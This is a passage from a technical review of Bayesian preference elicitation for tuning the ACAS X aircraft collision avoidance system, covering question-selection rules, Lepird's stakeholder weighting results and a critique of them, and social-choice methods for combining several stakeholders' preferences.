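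This would be a strange question to ask for a real collision avoidance system. A safety weight of 0.1 means that one NMAC counts as much as about 740 alerts, and few designers would give that weight a 20% chance. A limit on NMACs would also have removed D from the list beforehand. Value of information is a sensible guide only if the prior and the list of policies are sensible.

### When the best policies are still missing

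Calculating the value of a question means finding the best policy after every possible answer, and repeating this for every pair. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, prove that there is a shortcut. For each pair, one can calculate the expected utility of whichever policy the expert would choose:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(x),u(y)\}\big]$$

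EUBO stands for "expected utility of the best option". If the expert makes no mistakes, a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. Otherwise, the possible loss from using this shortcut grows in proportion to the noise in the answers. In the example, the better of A and D has an expected score of 0.882, compared with 0.909 for A and B and 0.914 for B and D, so the shortcut selects "A or D?".

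The shortcut still requires a list of achievable policies, but early in a search the best policy is probably one that nobody has simulated. The value of an answer then depends on which policy the designers would simulate next, what the simulation would show, and which policy they would choose after that. Each of these steps contains another optimisation or average. Lin and colleagues estimate that existing methods for this calculation would take several minutes per question, which is too slow while an expert is waiting.

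For each question, they therefore draw one plausible version of the simulator from the surrogate model, treat it as correct, and use EUBO to select two policies from it. As the surrogate becomes more accurate, the draws become more alike and the questions concentrate on outcomes that real policies can achieve.

Asking about every conceivable combination of metrics worked less well. The questions increasingly involved combinations that no design could produce, and the resulting utility models became less accurate about the best achievable design. For example, an expert's opinion of a policy with no NMACs and no alerts is of little use if no such policy exists.

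All these rules look only one question ahead. Planning a whole series of questions would be better in principle, but Lepird reports that an attempt by Craig Boutilier took over seven hours to compute for a choice among seven items. The resulting system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Forty questions about landings

*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) tests question selection on a problem close to ACAS X. Urban air mobility means short flights over cities in small aircraft. To test a collision avoidance system for these aircraft, engineers need a statistical model of how they fly. The equivalent model for manned aircraft came from nine months of US radar data with almost 400,000 encounters, but no such data existed for urban air vehicles because they weren't yet in service. Katz and colleagues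 wanted to build the model from an expert's sense of what looks realistic instead.

They modelled a landing as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the vehicle's altitude, vertical rate, ground speed and previous action, and the vehicle chooses among 16 combinations of vertical and horizontal acceleration. Two values were fixed. A landing earned a reward of 10,000, so that no question would waste time on a vehicle that never landed, and there was a small penalty for flying backwards. Three penalties were unknown:

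- acceleration
- jerk, meaning changes in acceleration
- speed within 50 feet of the ground

The three had to add up to 1, so there were really two numbers to learn.

These penalties are cost parameters, so the questions were about the landings they produce rather than their values. For each question, the computer took two sets of penalties from the current posterior and calculated the best policy for each. It then ran both policies from the same randomly chosen starting states and plotted the landings side by side. The expert would choose the plot that looked more realistic, and a logistic model turned the answer into a new posterior. This was practical because generating a question took under 15 seconds, whereas evaluating one ACAS X policy took about 20 minutes.

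Katz and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the sets of penalties $w_i$ and $w_j$. A *disagreement* rule selects two sets that are both plausible but far apart, by maximising

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

where $\mu$ determines how much the distance between them counts. The other rule adapts Q-Eval to uncertain answers. It finds the average of the sampled penalties, considers pairs whose dividing plane passes close to that average, and selects the pair that splits the samples most evenly.

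Both rules came close to the true penalties after about 40 questions. The disagreement rule got there faster, but its performance depended heavily on $\mu$. When $\mu$ was low, the two policies were too similar for the answer to be informative, and performance improved until $\mu$ reached about 500. Designers would need to find a good value of $\mu$ before relying on the rule with a real expert.

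Katz and colleagues estimate that an expert would need roughly 15 minutes to answer 40 questions. They didn't test this estimate on experts, because a program answered the questions according to a hidden set of penalties. Computing would take up to ten of the 15 minutes, leaving the expert about eight seconds per question to compare two plots and answer. The estimate seems optimistic, although faster computing would leave more time for each answer.

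Katz and colleagues also made the program give wrong answers at random. An error rate of 10% made little difference. At 20%, learning was slower but still came close to the true penalties after about 40 questions. At 30%, it did not get close in that many questions. They consider this a harsh test, because real experts are more likely to make mistakes when two policies are similar. However, the test leaves out consistent misunderstandings, which makes it lenient in that respect.

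### A table or the behaviour itself?

The form of the questions affects what the answers mean. Katz and colleagues show experts plots of landings, while in Lepird's method, experts compare metrics, which they can read from a table.

A table can show differences that nobody could see in a few examples. Policy A has one NMAC in 20,000 encounters and policy B has one in about 14,000. An expert who watched 20 randomly chosen encounters with B would have about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing an NMAC, so the two policies would look equally safe. Showing only encounters that end in an NMAC would solve this problem but make NMACs look common.

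A table of metrics doesn't show how a system behaves. Two policies can have the same reversal rate even if one reverses when an approaching aircraft turns suddenly and the other reverses for no apparent reason. The ACAS X reviewers cared about that difference and found it by examining individual encounters. An expert may also be unable to judge whether 0.32 alerts per encounter is a lot.

Showing experts behaviour can also distort the calculated weights, because experts may respond to something the model doesn't measure. For example, an expert may dislike a landing because of its curved path when the model contains only penalties for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. The algorithm will then fit the answer by changing one of those three penalties. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to find features that match what experts respond to. If experts compare tables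 of metrics instead, their answers are more likely to depend on the metrics in the formula, but a missing metric may go unnoticed.

Their plots also didn't show how varied the final model's behaviour would be. The model chooses actions partly at random to produce a realistic variety of landings, while the policies in the questions always chose the best action. The expert would therefore approve less varied behaviour than the model later generates.

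With twelve metrics, even a table can be hard to take in. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses comparisons between items described by only a few of their attributes. For ACAS X, a question might give only NMACs and reversals. This is easier to answer, but an expert may assume that a policy with fewer NMACs must have more alerts, and let that affect the answer. The analyst should state that all other metrics are equal.

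A sensible compromise is to show experts a table for rare events and overall rates, and a few matched encounters for behaviour. The analyst could then ask for the reason behind each choice. If no metric captures that reason, adding one is more important than collecting another answer. Bıyık also discusses letting people label each behaviour "bad", "neutral" or "good" when they compare them. The labels would reveal when an expert considers both policies unacceptable.

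### Alternating between searching and asking

At the start of a search, experts can compare only the few policies that exist. If designers wait until the end to ask them, the search may have run for months with the wrong weights. Designers can address both problems by alternating between searching and asking experts. They start with a rough guess at the weights, run the search for a while, ask experts about the policies it has found, and continue with weights based on the answers.

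Lin and colleagues formalised this loop as *Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration*. It uses two surrogate models. One predicts the metrics $f(x)$ of an untried design $x$, and the other predicts the utility $g$ that the expert would assign to those metrics. No simulations run during a questioning stage, so the next question can appear immediately. To choose what to simulate afterwards, the computer maximises a version of expected improvement:

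$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{\,g(f(x)) - \max_i g(f(x_i)),\; 0\,\big\}\Big]$$

where the $x_i$ are the designs already tried. The average covers uncertainty about the expert's preferences as well as about the simulator. The search can therefore continue with uncertain preferences, without pretending that the latest weights are exact.

They tested the loop on four design problems with three to nine metrics, including car safety and car cab design. After an initial batch of 16 or 32 designs, a simulated expert answered three rounds of 25 questions and chose the worse option 10% of the time. The versions that used EUBO with plausible outcomes found better designs than every other method except a search that knew the expert's true utility.

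Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds, with no statistically significant difference for these versions. A single round is useful if the experts are regulators and pilots who can't easily meet three times. However, the test problems had at most seven design parameters, and a first batch of 32 designs may give a much poorer picture of a system with dozens.

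In *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) studied the related choice of whether to ask questions during the search or to draw the Pareto front first and ask afterwards. They used four problems with three, six, nine and nine objectives. A simulated person compared 62 to 80 pairs, depending on the problem. The first 12 to 30 pairs were random, and EUBO selected the other 50.

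Asking experts for comparisons during the search gave better results on the three problems with six or nine objectives. Asking them afterwards often led to faster progress at first, but progress then stalled because the precomputed front was too coarse. With three objectives, the front was good enough that asking afterwards worked better. Huber and colleagues present the gains as curves and give no summary percentage.

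Their precomputed fronts also required far more simulation than would be feasible for ACAS X. For the larger problems, they ran 1,500 candidates for 2,500 generations, or 3.75 million evaluations. At 20 minutes each, that would take over 140 years. The interactive version isn't directly suitable either, because it requires a simulator fast enough to evaluate many designs before each question. For slow simulators, Huber and colleagues suggest adding a surrogate, as in the earlier loop.

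Adding 64 artificial comparisons, in which one option was better on every objective, improved the results modestly. A flexible utility model needs such comparisons to learn that fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are better. A weighted sum with positive weights has this preference built in, so it doesn't need them.

### Keeping the search on the Pareto front

A search guided by preferences may settle on a design that the expert likes even though a nearby design is better on every metric. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage to each round to prevent this. The round starts with one comparison and one new simulation, as in the earlier loop. The computer then looks for a small change that would improve all the metrics at once, and repeats this for up to ten steps or until no such change remains.

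The direction of each step comes from the surrogate model, whose slopes can be badly wrong even near designs already simulated. Ip and colleagues therefore simulate each new design, plus one more nearby to improve the estimate of the slope. Across 20 runs on each of six problems with two to four objectives, their method ended closer to the Pareto front and to the simulated person's favourite design than Lin and colleagues' method did. Most of this advantage disappeared when they relied on the surrogate's slopes without new simulations.

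This reduces the number of questions but requires more simulations. A single comparison may need up to 21 simulations, so the budget of 100 in the artificial test problems could run out after about five comparisons. For ACAS X, 21 simulations would take seven hours. That may be worthwhile when experts are hard to reach, but the results come only from simulated people who never preferred a design that was worse on every metric.

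### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. These tests used about 40 to 80, which is a reasonable starting point but doesn't guarantee that a real expert's weights will be accurate enough. An expert who has to weigh twelve metrics and tends to change their mind may need more questions.

A better rule is to stop when another answer is unlikely to change the decision. In the example with policies A, B and D, suppose the expert has chosen A over B. The safety weight must then be 0.7 or 0.9. This is still a wide range, but A is the best of the three under either weight. If no other policies will be considered, further questions about the weight would not change the choice.

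If the search is still running, it may find two policies that rank differently at 0.7 and 0.9. The analyst can check for this by drawing, say, 1,000 sets of weights from the posterior and finding the best available or predicted policy for each. If the same policy is best for nearly all of them, or the best policies have almost the same utility, the analyst can pause the questioning, but should resume it if new simulations change this result.

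When an expert answers inconsistently, asking more questions is sometimes the wrong remedy. If errors are random, a question with two possible answers provides at most 0.53 bits of information when the expert is wrong 10% of the time, but at most 0.12 bits when the expert is wrong 30% of the time. The second expert would need to answer more than four times as many questions to provide the same information. Repeating a few earlier comparisons gives a rough idea of how consistent an expert is. If the answers often change, improving how the comparisons are presented or discussing what the metrics mean makes more sense than asking more questions.

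If an expert runs out of time before the weights are settled, Huber and colleagues offer a short menu of designs, chosen so that the expert's favourite among them has the highest expected utility. They tried menus of one, four and 16 designs. Larger menus helped most when the person had answered few questions or made many mistakes, though each extra design added less than the one before.

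## What happened when stakeholders' comparisons were used to tune ACAS X?

Lepird tried the loop of searching and asking on ACAS X itself. He began with a small trial with one expert and two metrics, then used the method in the main optimisation, which took several months and drew on judgements from aviation bodies in the United States and Europe.

### A trial with two metrics

The trial varied two of the most important cost parameters and measured only safety and alerts. The search ran for 50 rounds with weights that Lepird calls naive, then split into two branches of 50 more rounds each. One branch kept the same weights. The other used new weights, which the Bayesian method derived from an expert's comparisons of policies from the first 50 rounds. The expert favoured policies that struck a suitable balance between safety and disturbance to normal traffic.

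| Metric | Naive weight | Weight after the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC rate | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| RA rate | 0.010 | 0.492 |

The number of alerts that count as much as one NMAC depends on the targets as well as the weights, and the thesis omits the targets. But for any given policy, that number is 96 times as large under the naive weights as under the new ones, whatever the targets are. With the targets from the earlier examples (0.00006 NMACs and 0.40 alerts per encounter), and for a policy that exactly meets both, it falls from 660,000 to about 6,900.

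This is a big shift to get from what Lepird describes as several comparisons. His exponential prior, based on the naive weights, put the chance that the weight on alerts would come so close to the weight on safety at only about 1%. The method evidently learned despite a poor first guess.

The branch with the naive weights kept looking among very safe policies and paid too little attention to alerts. The other branch found policies that, in Lepird's judgement, suited the expert's aims far better. He shows the results as box plots, on scales that run from about 0.00004 to 0.00008 for the NMAC rate and from 0.30 to 0.50 for nuisance alerts, but gives no averages. (The plots show nuisance alerts while the table of weights lists the RA rate. These are probably the same metric.)

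Both branches started from the same 50 policies and ran for equally long, so the difference between them must come from the weights or from luck. Luck is hard to rule out because each branch ran only once, but a 96-fold change in the relative weight of an NMAC should have a visible effect. The trial is much weaker evidence that 0.508 was the right weight, because any large move away from 0.990 would have led to fewer alerts. An engineer who heard the expert complain about alerts could have tried 0.7 without any algorithm, and the expert might have liked the result just as much. Lepird doesn't report asking the expert to compare policies from the two branches.

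### A score that punishes missed targets

For the main optimisation, Lepird tuned the eight most important cost parameters and measured twelve metrics of safety and operational suitability. His score was

$$u = \sum_i p_i \exp\!\left(\frac{m_i^2}{t_i^2}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the value of metric $i$, $t_i$ is its target and $p_i$ is its weight. He calls this a utility function, but it rises as a metric rises, and he counts a fall in a metric as an improvement. It therefore works as a cost, and the search has to look for low scores.

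The exponential penalises large misses heavily. A metric adds 1.3 times its weight to the score at half its target, 2.7 times at its target, and 55 times at twice its target. Good results elsewhere can hardly make up for a miss that large, so the formula works somewhat like a set of limits without forbidding anything.

The formula also lets the importance of an NMAC relative to an alert vary. With the weights from the trial, the example targets, and a policy that exactly meets the NMAC target, one NMAC counts as much as about 12,300 alerts if the alert rate is 20% below target, but only 3,700 if it is 20% above. That fits the worry that each extra alert does more harm once pilots are hearing too many. Compromise policies also fare better under the formula than under a plain weighted sum. Policy C from the earlier example still loses to A or B at every weight, but its smallest margin of defeat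 shrinks from 5% to 0.4%.

The score is still linear in the weights, so the Bayesian method works as before. But the targets now matter a lot. If a metric is exactly on target, lowering its target by 10% changes the trade-offs at that point as much as raising its weight by 56%. Lepird doesn't report consulting the stakeholders about the targets, and he doesn't publish the ones used in this optimisation.

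### Five policies and twelve nameless metrics

The designers set the twelve starting weights by intuition, ran the search for several weeks and picked five of the best policies. They showed these to the FAA, SESAR (a European programme for modernising air traffic management), potential manufacturers and pilot associations. Each group said which policies it preferred, given its stake in the project, and commented on their quality.

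According to the brief comments, metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, metrics 3 and 4 should be improved even if this made metrics 1 and 2 worse, and metric 12 also needed improvement.

Lepird publishes the metrics' values but not their names, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Metrics 1 and 2 average about 26 and 2 in a million respectively, which suggests that they count NMACs or something equally rare. If so, the stakeholders were willing to accept more NMACs in exchange for improvements elsewhere. That would be the most important judgement in the exercise, but outsiders cannot confirm that the stakeholders made it.

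To adjust the weights, the designers fed the stakeholders' comparisons, but not their comments, into the algorithm. They used the old weights as the prior means and took the posterior means as the new weights. They set the standard deviation of every weight to 0.1, which is large for this purpose. Six of the metrics started with weights of 0.05 or less. If an expert whose mean weights match the starting weights compares two policies that differ in only one of these six metrics, the chance under the model that the expert chooses the worse policy is between 31% and 43%, depending on the metric. For metric 2, which started at 0.225, the chance is about 1%. A single answer therefore gives little information about the metrics that the designers had considered minor.

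The table gives the weights and the average values of the metrics before and after the comparisons. Lower values are better.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Average before | Average after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 | −6% |
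| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 | −8% |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 | +15% |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | +3% |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 | +33% |
| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 | −31% |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 | +9% |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 | −3% |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 | −3% |

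### The new weights

The weights changed in the direction the comments suggested. The combined weight on metrics 1 and 2 fell from 0.30 to 0.15, while the combined weight on metrics 3 and 4 rose from 0.16 to 0.21. The weight on metric 12 more than quadrupled. This agreement is the best evidence in the case that the algorithm captured what the stakeholders thought that day, because it had no access to the comments and the weights could have contradicted them. But the comments came from the same people looking at the same five policies, so the agreement doesn't show that they had thought their preferences through.

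Two other changes are harder to explain. The weight on metric 6 rose nearly sevenfold and the weight on metric 9 fell by almost four fifths, but Lepird reports no comments about either metric.

The small number of policies may be the cause. Each answer depends only on how the two policies' metrics differ. With five policies, all of these differences follow from four of them, those between the first policy and each of the others. So however many people answer, their comparisons can determine at most four combinations of the twelve weights, and the rest depend on the prior. Suppose the policies people liked did well on both metric 6 and metric 12. The algorithm would then tend to raise both weights, even if nobody cared about metric 6. A sixth policy that did well on only one of the two metrics could have separated their effects.

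The five policies were also among the best by the old weights. If those weights had led the search to the wrong part of the Pareto front, all five would come from there, and the stakeholders could only say which way to move. This is a reason to repeat the process, and Lepird says he did so several times afterwards.

### Did the policies get better?

The stakeholders had asked for improvements in three metrics, and all three improved. Metric 3 fell by 6% and metric 4 by 8%. Metric 12 fell by only about 3%, even though it had by far the largest weight in the second search.

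Lepird finds it interesting that metrics 1 and 2 hardly got worse, although the stakeholders had been willing to sacrifice them. Each average changed by about one part in 2,000 or less. Averages over many different policies seldom agree that closely unless the metric hardly depends on the parameters the search varies. If that is the case here, the search could hardly have given up performance on metrics 1 and 2, and their stability can't be used to judge the quality of the new weights.

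The trade-off was that metric 5 got worse by 15%, metric 7 by 33% and metric 9 by 9%. The worse results on metrics 5 and 9 make sense because their weights had fallen, but the weight on metric 7 had risen slightly. In the comments that Lepird reports, nobody offered to sacrifice any of these three metrics.

Metric 6 didn't improve either, even with its much larger weight. It may already have been so far below its target that changes in it hardly affected the score. The eight cost parameters may have had little effect on it, or improving it may have conflicted with metric 12. Knowing the targets would help to narrow down these explanations.

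Metric 11 fell by 90% after its weight was halved. This is the largest change in the table, but Lepird doesn't mention it. A misplaced decimal point would explain it, since a fall from 0.1264 to 0.123 would be about 3%, similar to the changes in metrics 10 and 12. The table probably has at least one other error, because the old weights add up to exactly 1 but the new ones add up to 0.9988, and rounding can't explain all of the gap. The fall in metric 11 might also be real, but then something other than its weight must have caused it.

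Eight of the twelve metrics in the table moved in the direction their change in weight would suggest. If a coin toss had decided each metric's direction, at least eight would have matched about 19% of the time.

The averages can also be put back into the scoring formula with the new weights. The real targets aren't available, but if each is assumed to equal the metric's average before the comparisons, the score changes by less than 0.1%, even with the printed 90% fall in metric 11. If metric 11 actually ended at the suspected value of 0.123, the score gets about 3% worse. With targets 25% looser, the score improves by 1% using the printed value and worsens by 1% using the suspected one. Other targets could give a clearer result either way, but the published averages don't establish that the second search did better, even by its own weights.

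That doesn't prove the search failed, because averages are a poor measure of a search. Expected improvement is designed to evaluate some doubtful policies, and designers need only one good policy at the end. The best policy's values before and after the comparisons would have been much more informative.

### The missing control run

The main weakness, which Lepird acknowledges, is that the second search started where the first one ended, so one would expect it to find better policies even with the old weights. A rigorous test would rerun the optimisation without the comparisons, but he says this would have taken too much computing and too much of people's time.

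The problem may run in both directions. A surrogate search starts by evaluating policies across the whole range of parameters, and many of these will be poor. If the first average includes them, the later average will look better by comparison. The thesis doesn't make clear whether they are included.

A full control run would have taken weeks, but branching, as in the small trial, would have allowed a shorter one. At 25 minutes per policy, evaluating 50 more policies with the old weights would have taken about 21 hours. With eight parameters, 50 policies might not have been enough to reveal a difference, but they would have given some idea of how far the metrics would have improved without the new weights.

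Lepird defends his result by arguing that it is easy to believe that different weights lead to different policies. Few people would dispute this, but it is harder to show that the new policies suit the stakeholders better than those that more searching would have produced, either with the old weights or with weights adjusted by hand after reading the comments.

### The sponsors' approval

The FAA's TCAS programme office, which paid for the work, saw the best policies from the second search and was very positive about the balance between the metrics. It had good reason to reject a policy that pilots or controllers would refuse to accept, so its approval shows that the search produced at least one policy that a well-informed customer was happy with.

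It doesn't show that this customer would have been unhappy with a policy from the old weights. The sponsors presumably also knew that the second search was meant to reflect the stakeholders' wishes, which might have made them more generous. The FAA was only one of the bodies whose answers went into the weights, and Lepird doesn't report what the pilot associations, the manufacturers or SESAR thought of the final policies.

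He adds that in later rounds the algorithm again found weights that satisfied as many of the preferences as possible, stayed fairly close to the earlier weights and were consistent with the stakeholders' comments. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The claim that the weights stayed fairly close is also hard to reconcile with the table, where one weight rises nearly sevenfold.

Because the metrics' names are secret, nobody outside the project can tell whether a weight of 0.232 on one metric is sensible, or whether two metrics measure nearly the same thing and so count twice. Pilots also can't find out whether their association agreed to put less weight on preventing collisions.

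Some of this secrecy wasn't needed to protect the sponsor. The thesis could have listed the five policies' values under the same anonymous numbers, along with the targets and the number of comparisons each body made. It could also have included the answers without saying who gave them. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation and checked whether the answers called for a higher weight on metric 6.

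### Later versions of ACAS X

Public records from later years show stakeholders still shaping the trade-offs, but they don't show whether anyone was using this method. RTCA's *SC 147 Sept 2016 Summary* (2016) has the minutes of the committee writing the US performance standards for ACAS X. Robert Klaus of Lincoln Laboratory, whom Lepird thanks for technical guidance, presented a version called Run15. Stakeholders had asked for changes to an earlier form of it. After the changes, the consensus was that the trade-off between safety and operational suitability was acceptable, and all the key metrics were significantly better than those of TCAS.

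That meeting included people from the FAA, the European Aviation Safety Agency, Boeing, Honeywell and the Air Line Pilots Association. These are much the same kinds of organisations that had compared the five policies. But the minutes contain nothing about metric weights or pairwise comparisons, and "consensus" could mean anything from a careful exchange of views to a lack of objections.

Flight tests brought out judgements that are difficult to get from a table of metrics. RTCA's *SC 147 Mar 2018 Summary* (2018) reports that the evaluation of one version covered 392 flights and 1,333 encounters. In some of these encounters, pilots received only a traffic alert and wondered whether they should also have had an RA. If fewer alerts always improve the score, the score cannot reflect that concern.

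NASA researchers were still collecting pilots' opinions in 2026, after ACAS Xa had entered service. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, describe five online sessions of about four hours each, with twelve pilots in total. The pilots considered whether the system should stop giving RAs below 900 or 500 feet on approach, and below 1,100 or 400 feet on departure. They worked through eleven scenarios, filled in a short questionnaire and then discussed two open questions. Choosing between two heights is close to a pairwise comparison between policies, but only one feature changes at a time, and the pilots had several hours to explain their answers.

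## How should the preferences of several stakeholders be combined?

Lepird fitted one model, with a single set of mean weights, to the answers of all the ACAS X stakeholders. If two stakeholders disagree, the model can represent their answers only as those of one expert whose preferences vary from one comparison to the next.

### One model for everyone

Suppose a regulator puts 0.9 of the weight on safety and 0.1 on alerts, while a pilot group reverses these weights. Real pilots care a great deal about collisions, but extreme weights make the effects easy to see. With the usual targets, one NMAC counts as much as 60,000 alerts for the regulator and about 740 for the pilots. The regulator therefore prefers policy A, which has fewer NMACs, and the pilots prefer policy B, which has fewer alerts.

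If each body compares A and B once, there is a 93% chance that the mean safety weight is 0.5, as with the self-contradicting expert in the earlier example. If both repeat their answers, that chance rises to over 99%, so the result looks more certain even though neither body holds a weight close to 0.5. After one answer each, the average weight is 0.51, which selects B, the policy the regulator likes least of A, B and C.

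The estimate also depends heavily on which policies the bodies compare. When opposite answers cancel out, the best-fitting weight is the one at which the two policies tie, which is about 0.545 for A and B. If the bodies had compared two policies that differ by 20,000 alerts for each NMAC, they would still have disagreed, but the best-fitting weight would have been 0.75, which selects A.

The result also depends on how many people answer for each stakeholder. If three people answer for the regulator and one for the pilots, the average weight rises to 0.60 and A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Lepird drew on dozens of experts, so a body that sent more experts, or whose experts answered more questions, would have had more influence on the weights.

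Interpreting the model's normal distribution as a varied population, instead of one wavering expert, would fit these stakeholders poorly. With Lepird's standard deviation of 0.1, the regulator and the pilots would each be four standard deviations from an average of 0.5.

### Averages, shares and regret

A simple improvement is to estimate each body's weights from its own answers and then average the weights across bodies. Extra answers make a body's estimate more precise but don't give it more influence. In the example, the average safety weight is 0.5, so B ranks first.

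However, this average depends on the scale, so the designers' choice of target can decide the outcome even though averaging looks neutral. If they double the alert target to 0.80 and both bodies keep the same trade-offs, the bodies' safety weights become 0.82 and 0.05. The average is now 0.44, which makes one NMAC count as much as about 10,300 alerts instead of 6,700, and A wins.

Designers can also give each body a fixed share of the influence. With the original targets, A wins if the regulator's share is above about 56%, and B wins if it is lower. Someone has to justify the chosen shares and decide whether two pilot associations get one share or two. Having to justify these choices is an advantage over pooling, where the shares depend on who happened to answer.

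Another approach is to protect whichever body loses most. A body's *regret* is how much worse a policy scores than that body's favourite:

| | Regulator's score | Pilots' score | Regulator's regret | Pilots' regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.87 | 1.16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Policy B | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Policy C | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst regret selects C, the compromise that is both bodies' second choice and that no weighted sum can select. But adding another policy can change this result, even if the regulator would never accept that policy. If the search also finds policy D, which hardly ever alerts and has four times the target rate of NMACs, D becomes the pilots' favourite. Their regret rises to 0.56 for C and 0.35 for B, so B now has the smallest worst regret and is selected instead of C.

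The *egalitarian* voting rule needs only rankings. It selects the option whose worst position in anyone's ranking is highest, which among A, B and C is again C. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, describe how to apply this and other voting rules to incomplete rankings. They calculate how far each option could fall short of the true winner once the missing preferences are known, and use this to choose whom to ask next and what to ask. In their experiments, they often found the best option after voters had given only a small part of their rankings, which would help when officials and pilots have little time.

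### Leaving the decision to someone

Designers can also report the disagreement and let a named authority settle it. In the example, A is better than B if one NMAC is worth more than 8,000 alerts, and worse if it is worth less. The regulator puts the figure at 60,000 and the pilots put it at 740, and both rank C second. The report could contain just these facts. The authority then chooses a policy and explains why.

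This seems the best default for a system like ACAS X, because only a few bodies take part and a regulator has to approve the result anyway. It is not neutral, since the FAA would be both a party to the disagreement and an obvious candidate to settle it. It also takes more computing, because the search should run with each body's weights to find the policies each would want.

*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* offers a framework that suits this approach. It provides a general tree of objectives for automated driving, possible measures for those objectives, and utility functions that governments, manufacturers or passengers can adapt to their own ethical views. Its developers tested it in simulation. A common tree lets the parties see whether they disagree about the objectives or only about the weights, but someone still has to choose among the resulting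 policies.

A stakeholder body may also be divided internally. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert answer that two options are *incomparable*, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Researchers commonly discard such cases, but Drago and colleagues use them to learn where objectives conflict. Their method is for one expert with several objectives, but a pilot association with divided members could give the same answer instead of forcing a vote. Allowing this answer makes the preference model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles it sensibly can keep the convexity of ordinary preference models, so an algorithm may stop at the wrong estimate.

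### What the theorems rule out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result on combining rankings. In its usual form, it concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Such a rule should work for every possible set of individual rankings, follow any preference that everyone shares, and rank any two options using only how individuals rank those two. The theorem shows that a rule can meet all three conditions only if one individual is a dictator, whose ranking always prevails.

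Despite the theorem, majority voting can still work in some practical cases. If there are only two metrics and every body uses a weighted sum, the bodies can be ordered by the weight they give to safety. With an odd number of bodies, the majority on any pair of policies always agrees with the body in the middle, so majority voting gives a consistent ranking. With twelve metrics, there is generally no single ordering that works this way, and majorities can prefer policy A to B, B to C, and C to A.

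John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses utilities instead of rankings. It assumes that every individual, and the group as a whole, chooses among gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This supports using averages or fixed shares, because a weighted sum of the bodies' scores is also a weighted sum of the metrics. But the theorem doesn't determine the shares or provide a common scale for the bodies' utilities. The lack of a common scale is why doubling the alert target could reverse the choice between A and B.

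Fitting weights to everyone's pooled answers can rank option X above option Y even though every person prefers Y. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic model described earlier, when the score is a weighted sum of known features.

In their proof, options X and Y are nearly identical, but Y has slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2. The smaller of two groups dislikes feature 1, and the larger group values feature 2 highly, so everyone prefers Y. The groups disagree about four other options, which differ from X and Y much more than X and Y differ from each other. Fitting the model to the groups' answers about these four options puts so much weight on feature 1 that the model ranks X above Y.

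Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the result holds even when everyone ranks every option. But the result is purely theoretical and doesn't show how often such violations occur. It also doesn't directly cover Lepird's normal model, where the standard deviation of the score difference varies from pair to pair. Estimating each body's weights separately and then averaging them avoids the problem, because if every body's weights favour Y, any average that gives each body a positive share favours Y too.

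The violation can't occur if the model gives each option its own score, regardless of its features. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model then behaves like the *Borda count*, where an option gets a point for every option ranked below it. In the example, A, B and C each get two points. If the search adds a near-copy of A that is slightly worse on both metrics, A gets four points, B and C get three each, and the copy gets two. A now wins only because of the copy, much as in the rank reversals of AHP. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions earlier work showing that a suitable reweighting of the comparisons can prevent this effect.

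Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that always follows unanimous preferences, and follows majority preferences whenever some set of weights can reproduce all of them. More recently, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reported an algorithm that violated these two principles less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model. Majority preferences are of little use, though, when there are only two stakeholders and they disagree, such as one regulator and one pilot group.

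### Five criteria for a self-driving car

Choosing between A and B by coin toss at each encounter would give the regulator an average regret of 0.13 and the pilots 0.16, both lower than under C. People have preferred such a mixture in an experiment.

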